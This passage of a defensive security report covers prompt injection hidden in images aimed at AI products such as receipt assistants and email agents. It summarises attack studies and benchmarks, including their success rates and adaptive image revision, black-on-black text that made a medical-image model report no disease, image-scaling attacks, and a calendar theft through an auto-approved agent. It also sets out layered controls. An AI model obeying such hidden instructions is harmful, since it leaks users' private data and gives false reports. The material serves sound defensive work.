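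The study has limits for a developer who accepts images, and it tested only text attacks. Its automated search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely see, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL that fix the plan in advance, because most of the chosen attacks could not work against such designs. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

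Adapting the attack matters for images too. In the September 2026 study of document images, Chen and colleagues first reused wording from earlier successful attacks and got the exact unwanted tool call 6% of the time on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After they revised each image in response to the model's answers, the rate rose to 47% on both. This is the rate without any defence in their comparison of seven defences.

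#### Adaptive testing in a company

A company can give testers a full description of its defences, a copy of the product and a fixed amount of time, then report the best result and the number of attempts. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence. Hiding defences from testers would make the system look safer than it is against an attacker who has worked them out. The testers should include someone who did not build the defences, and the company should restrict access to any attack that works.

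### Benchmarks for instructions in images

Public benchmarks give a company ready-made cases and a way to compare models, though none covers the whole path of an uploaded file.

VPI-Bench (ICLR 2026) has 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each case combines an ordinary user request with a malicious instruction in an advertisement, message or email. Some agents could use files and run commands on a simulated computer, so the benchmark can test whether an attack leads to stolen or altered files. Cao and colleagues scored attempts and completed attacks separately. GPT-4o, working through a browser, attempted the attacker's task in 94.7% of the BBC cases and completed it in 49.1%.

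A person watching the screen would easily notice VPI-Bench's instructions. They are also in the pages' code, so a browser agent could read them without using the picture. The attacks are fixed, and their style is dated. When Chen and colleagues wrote similar instructions into document images, they got the exact tool call in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their own adapted images succeeded far more often on all three.

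MMA-SafetyBench, from October 2026, is broader. Its 1,083 cases cover websites, desktop programs, phones, documents and video, and the document cases include receipts with forged audit stamps. The attacker's goal appeared in the output for 51.5% of the document cases with GPT-5, 58.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. Those rates partly reflect the set-up, because the system prompt told document agents to obey administrative notices in the files. With a neutral prompt, the rates fell to 46.0%, 51.5% and 16.0%. Cui and colleagues also ran the tasks without attacks, and the nine models completed 84% of them on average.

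| Benchmark | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench | Attempts and completed attacks on working imitation websites | Hidden text, uploaded files, adaptive attacks |
| VisualLeakBench | Text copied from an image into notes, emails or searches | Whether the model obeys the text, and what happens after the tool call |
| MMA-SafetyBench | Five settings, with neutral prompts and harmless tasks | Adaptive attacks, and whether a chosen click took effect |

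None of the three covers a product's own resizing. A company can still use their test cases, run them through its own upload process and add the missing records.

### Three calculations for reading the results

#### Repeated attempts

Suppose 4% of attempts succeed and an attacker can send 50 invoices. If the attempts are independent, each fails with probability 0.96, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

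1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.13 = 87%

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. An attacker with 100 tries still got through in most cases, so a company should limit how many files a stranger can submit.

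#### No false alarms

ScaleGuard, the detector that compares an image's text at several sizes, flagged none of 70 clean images. To find how high its true false positive rate could be, let f be that rate. The chance of 70 clean results in a row is (1 − f)⁷⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)⁷⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/70) ≈ 4.2%

At that rate, a company with 1,000 receipts a day would get about 42 false alarms daily. Zhao and colleagues report the zero as a count, not a guarantee. A tester would need to run about 300 clean files without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

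The same calculation applies when every attack fails. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent samples, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. This limit applies only to similar scenarios and attacks. After 6,000 attempts on one assistant failed, Willison (2026) pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed, and advised against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

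#### Two filters

If two filters each miss 25% of hostile files, it is tempting to multiply the rates and expect the pair to miss 6.25%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Out of 100 hostile files, filter A misses 25. If filter B's failures are unrelated to A's, B misses a quarter of those 25, so together they miss 6.25% of the files. If B fails on exactly the same files as A, together they miss 25%.

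Two filters that both depend on OCR are probably close to the second case, since text too distorted for one to detect may well get past the other. An adaptive attacker will also look for files that both filters miss, and Nasr and colleagues found that attacks could get past combined detectors. Testers should run both filters on the same hostile files and count the ones that neither flags. They should also count false alarms for the pair, because a clean file has two chances of being flagged.

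### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it. Four kinds of change call for a new test.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model or model version | All four results and the harmless tasks, with attacks revised for the new model |
| Image library or its version | The resized copies, then every later stage if the copies differ |
| Provider's resizing rule or default detail setting | The size the model receives, text that appears or disappears, and every later stage |
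| Tool, permission or approval setting | Attempts and effects for each tool, including combinations with existing tools |

A newer model can be more vulnerable than an older one. In VPI-Bench's computer-use tests, attacks on the imitation Amazon site succeeded 4.4% of the time against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 31.7% against Sonnet 3.7. On Messenger, the older model was more vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 51.3% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the newer one.

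Adding a tool can change the results just as much. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models copied personal details into saved notes in 86.3% of runs and into emails in 71.3%, but into web searches in only 1.0%. A company that had tested its assistant only with search would not know how it behaves with a notes tool.

Providers can also change a hosted model or its image processing while the customer's code stays the same. A fixed test set gives a poor estimate of security, but running the same files each week makes these changes easier to spot. The set should include clean receipts with small print as well as attacks, and testers should run each file several times to separate a real change from ordinary variation. If the results change, the company can repeat the adaptive test before relying on the old figures again.

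## Choosing controls for three kinds of product

Few companies need every control tested so far. A hidden instruction that succeeds can do much less harm in a service that only describes pictures than in an agent that reads someone's email, so the service needs far fewer controls.

| | Image description service | Receipt assistant | General agent with email, files and web access |
|---|---|---|---|
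| Worst realistic outcome | Someone relies on a false description, such as a diseased organ reported as healthy | A colleague's records leave the company, or a false claim gets paid | Private mail and files go to a stranger, or the agent destroys someone's work |
| Install first | No tools or memory, no outside images or links in replies, one resized copy for user and model | Fixed email recipients, narrow tools, separate reader and planner, amounts checked against card records | No session that combines private data, strangers' files and an open way out; isolated execution; short-lived credentials; approval for rare, serious actions |
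| Optional | OCR screening, comparing the text at several sizes | A detector that sends flagged receipts to staff, a model trained to ignore instructions in images | Masked screenshots, a classifier that reviews each tool call, input filters |
| Cost | Almost none for the first controls, seconds or more per picture for the optional ones | Staff time for cash receipts and unfamiliar merchants | Unfinished tasks, slower work and interruptions |
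| Remaining risk | False descriptions | Plausible false amounts with no independent record | Leaks through permitted destinations, and harmful actions that the user approves |

### The description service

In the 2025 study that Vivian summarises, Clusmann and colleagues printed instructions on medical images in ordinary type, some of it black on black to imitate a radiology display. The model still named the type of examination and the organ correctly, but reported no disease. A doctor who checked only the examination type and organ would have had more reason to trust the false conclusion.

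Removing tools doesn't prevent this harm. Where a wrong description could injure someone, a qualified person has to examine the original picture, which takes up much of the time the service was meant to save. A preview doesn't help people who use the service because they can't see the picture. The service can quote any writing in the picture separately from the description, so the listener may notice a sentence that doesn't belong. But a model that follows the hidden instruction may leave out the quotation.

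The first controls in the table stop the service from becoming more powerful than it looks. Adding memory or web search turns it into a small agent, which needs some of the controls in the other columns.

Phone apps need particular care with resizing. Trail of Bits expects image-scaling attacks to matter more on mobile devices, where software more often enforces a fixed image size and the standard frameworks offer poor resizing methods.

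The optional checks are too slow to be worthwhile for holiday photos, but the delay could be acceptable in a service for medical or legal documents. A limit on requests adds less delay. OWASP's *Input threats* calculates that an attack needing 10,000 attempts would take about a week at one attempt per minute. However, the limit does little against an attacker who can practise on the same model elsewhere.

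### The receipt assistant

A dishonest employee gains if the company reimburses ten times the cost of a meal. An outsider such as a hotel gains little from that, but might gain from the company's private records. Restricting the tools therefore protects mainly against outsiders, while checking the amount protects mainly against employees. If the company also pays suppliers from their invoices, an outsider can gain directly from a false total or bank account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to change payment details.

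Restricting the email tool is the easiest improvement and takes away nothing the product needs. Separating the reader from the planner takes more development work and adds a model call for each receipt, but the assistant remains just as useful.

If a company receives 1,000 receipts a day, 150 of them have no card record and each comparison takes 30 seconds, checking amounts takes staff 75 minutes a day. If staff check flagged receipts at the same speed, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would add about five minutes, and one with SnapGuard's 9% rate would add about 45. Either could be worth using to choose receipts for review.

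With these controls in place, the main remaining danger is a false but believable amount for a cash receipt. An employee could do the same without AI by altering the printed total, so finance departments already have audits and spending limits for this kind of fraud. The person who checks the amount against the photo should not be the one who receives the money.

### The general agent

A general agent needs several limits because attackers have found ways around each of them. According to Trail of Bits, earlier attacks on coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, exploited unsafe actions that a sandbox still permitted, overly broad lists of allowed domains, and settings that the agent could change to avoid asking for confirmation.

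Dividing the work into sessions is the best first step because it needs no special model. OWASP also recommends tighter caps on tool calls and outgoing requests for agents that process untrusted content. If a task normally requires two emails, the software can stop the session at the fifth. A cap won't prevent the first leak, but it can limit how many bad messages the agent sends.

Masked screenshots give stronger protection, but SA-CUA left many more tasks unfinished and Secure-CUA was much slower than an unprotected agent. A company might accept the slower design for an agent that works overnight, but not for one that people wait for.

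The classifier that reviews each call should be an optional control because it can still miss a dangerous action. But it is a better use of money than another input filter, because it examines the action regardless of what kind of file led to it.

### Who can see what, and who should act

No single party sees everything that happens between a file's upload and the system's action, so each control should belong to someone who can observe the problem and change the relevant part of the system.

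| Party | Main duties | What it can observe | What it usually can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model, document how it processes files, announce changes | The image in the form the model received it, and patterns across customers | Who wrote a file, and what a customer's tool did after a call |
| Application developer | Choose the tools, separate reading from acting, keep logs | Uploads, the request sent to the provider, proposed tool calls | The provider's internal processing, and each customer's business relationships |
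| Deploying organisation | Grant accounts and permissions, approve destinations, respond to incidents | Its own mail, accounts and network | The model's input, unless the developer supplies logs |
| User | State the task, check what appears on the screen | The original file, the reply and any approval prompt | The resized copy, hidden text layers and calls that run without a prompt |

The calendar theft through Gemini CLI exploited a risk that none of these parties had fully covered. An employee whose IT department had installed both products might never have seen Google's warning about automatic approval, or known that Zapier's configuration had turned it on. Zapier and the IT department were much better placed to prevent the theft than the person who uploaded the file.

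Companies can reduce such gaps by writing down who does what. OWASP advises that if a provider can't practically limit how often people use a model but the deploying organisation can, they should explicitly delegate that duty and document it. Similarly, if the provider shrinks images on its own servers, the companies need to agree whether it will keep the smaller copies and whether a customer can get them after an incident.

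The deploying organisation also needs a way to stop the agent. A misled agent may continue to act during an investigation, so OWASP recommends controls that work without the agent's cooperation, such as revoking its credentials or isolating its session. The developer has to build these controls, but only the organisation can decide to take the expenses system offline, and it may need to do so outside working hours.

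Users can reasonably take responsibility for the clear requests they make and for what they approve when the prompt shows the real recipient and contents, but not for pixels or text that the product never showed them.

### What the published guidance recommends

OWASP, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and several large model providers all advise developers to limit what a misled model can do, but they give much less advice on handling images.

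#### OWASP

Prompt injection again ranks first in the current edition of OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, released on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). OWASP acknowledges that no method reliably prevents it, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that developers should assume attacks will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and should limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

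*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, calls injection through images, audio and video, which the OWASP entry now covers, "an increasingly viable and mostly undefended vector". That is fair for video, but developers now have several tested but incomplete defences for images.

OWASP divides its advice between two lists, according to Respan (2026), a company that tests AI agents. One, for language-model applications, covers a model used as one component of a product. The other, first published in December 2025, covers agents with tools and memory. The first list applies to the description service and the second to the general agent. The receipt assistant falls between the two, and OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases.

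The ranking is weak evidence of how often attacks happen. OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to a collection of incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had counted only incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to the effort companies put into defence, which is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried or victims rarely noticed.

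By contrast, misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote. The operator of a description service should therefore take ordinary mistakes at least as seriously as hostile pictures.

#### The NCSC and NIST

The NCSC's advice comes from its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an attack on databases, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have a similar fix. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its privileges.

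David C accepts that marking outside material as data can make attacks harder, but warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection and against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, which attackers can always reword. The main protection should be ordinary software that constrains the system's actions. Developers should also watch for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the early failures may give a warning. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

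The NCSC post uses the example of hidden text in a job applicant's CV and doesn't discuss images, audio or video. Limiting what the system can do works the same way when the instructions are hidden in a photograph, but a developer who followed only this post would have no reason to check how resizing changes an image.

OWASP's 2026 guide maps its risks to nine frameworks, including two from NIST, the US standards institute: the AI Risk Management Framework and NIST AI 600-1, its profile for generative AI. The mapping, which Invicti describes, helps an organisation record a finding under the right heading in an existing compliance programme. It doesn't resolve engineering questions, such as which copy of an image to screen.

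#### The model providers

The providers' guides are more concrete about images. OpenAI and Anthropic publish size limits and intend their models to treat instructions in shared material as information. Neither company says which method it uses to resize images, and Google doesn't either. All three companies, like the NCSC, recommend limiting the model's actions with controls outside the model.

NVIDIA would put more effort into checking outputs than into filtering inputs. Schneider, an independent practitioner, would still clean the inputs for each type of media, and would combine this with a two-model design and continuous output checks. The difference is one of emphasis, since both expect some instructions to reach the model. Schneider's combination suits the receipt assistant better, because removing a PDF's text layer takes little effort and checking the output can't recover a total that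 the model has already misreported.

#### Questions that remain for the practitioner

The NCSC post includes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should fall to that person's level. The rule is easy to apply to an email with one author, but harder to apply to a screenshot of a web page, which may contain an advertisement, a news article and comments from fifty people. Software can't always tell which pixels came from whom. The cautious choice is the lowest privilege level among them, but that can stop the model from doing its job. A hotel has no right to file a guest's expense claim, so a model that had read the hotel's invoice couldn't file one either. The receipt assistant avoids this problem by letting only checked values leave the reader.

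An employee who authorises every step on a photographed form may also authorise one they cannot see. The product can show the extracted steps for approval before acting, though people will tire of reviewing them when forms are long.

The NCSC advises avoiding systems with intolerable risk but does not provide a way to measure that risk. A company has to estimate it from its own adaptive tests and from the damage one successful attack could do.

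### Whether a general agent should read strangers' files at all

According to HackerDNA, OWASP's 2026 guide uses Willison's three dangerous abilities as a check before deployment. By this check, a general agent should not open a stranger's picture while it can read the user's mail and send messages.

A book chapter from the technical publisher Manning acknowledges the danger but argues that useful assistants often need all three abilities, so containment is a more realistic goal than prevention. To handle all of a person's email, for example, an assistant must read messages from outsiders, use private information to answer them, and send replies.

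The two sides also start from different ideas about permissions. Manning recommends matching them to the identity of the user who makes the request. That works against a hostile contractor, who gets only a contractor's access. It does little for an innocent employee, who is entitled to read all the mail that an attacker wants to steal. The NCSC's rule protects the employee by reducing access to what the author of the file may have. A product that faces both threats can combine the two:

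allowed = P(user) ∩ P(author₁) ∩ … ∩ P(authorₙ)

Here P is the set of things each person may see or do, and the authors are everyone who wrote material the session has read.

Better models strengthen the case for convenience, but low failure rates can still add up across a large organisation. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has an agent that reads 100 outside items on each of 250 working days. If one item in 10,000 is hostile and 1% of hostile items succeed, the company can expect

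1,000 × 100 × 250 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 25

successful attacks a year. The share of hostile items is an assumption, and a company could face far fewer. But Claude Opus 5's clean record in 129 browser scenarios can't rule out a success rate of 1%. Whether 25 successes would be tolerable depends on what each one could do. Twenty-five misplaced calendar entries would be an annoyance, while 25 stolen client lists could end the business.

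The evidence supports keeping the three abilities separate by default, especially when an agent works unattended or holds other people's confidential data. Asking the user to approve each message in a busy inbox is a poor substitute, because few testers in Anthropic's study refused a dangerous command.

For ordinary correspondence, a developer can limit the session to messages that the correspondent has already sent or received. A hidden instruction in an attached picture could still cause a rude or false reply, but the session would contain no secrets to leak. The user would have to add any other documents, such as a contract or last month's accounts, and finding and attaching these is some of the work people most want a general agent to do.
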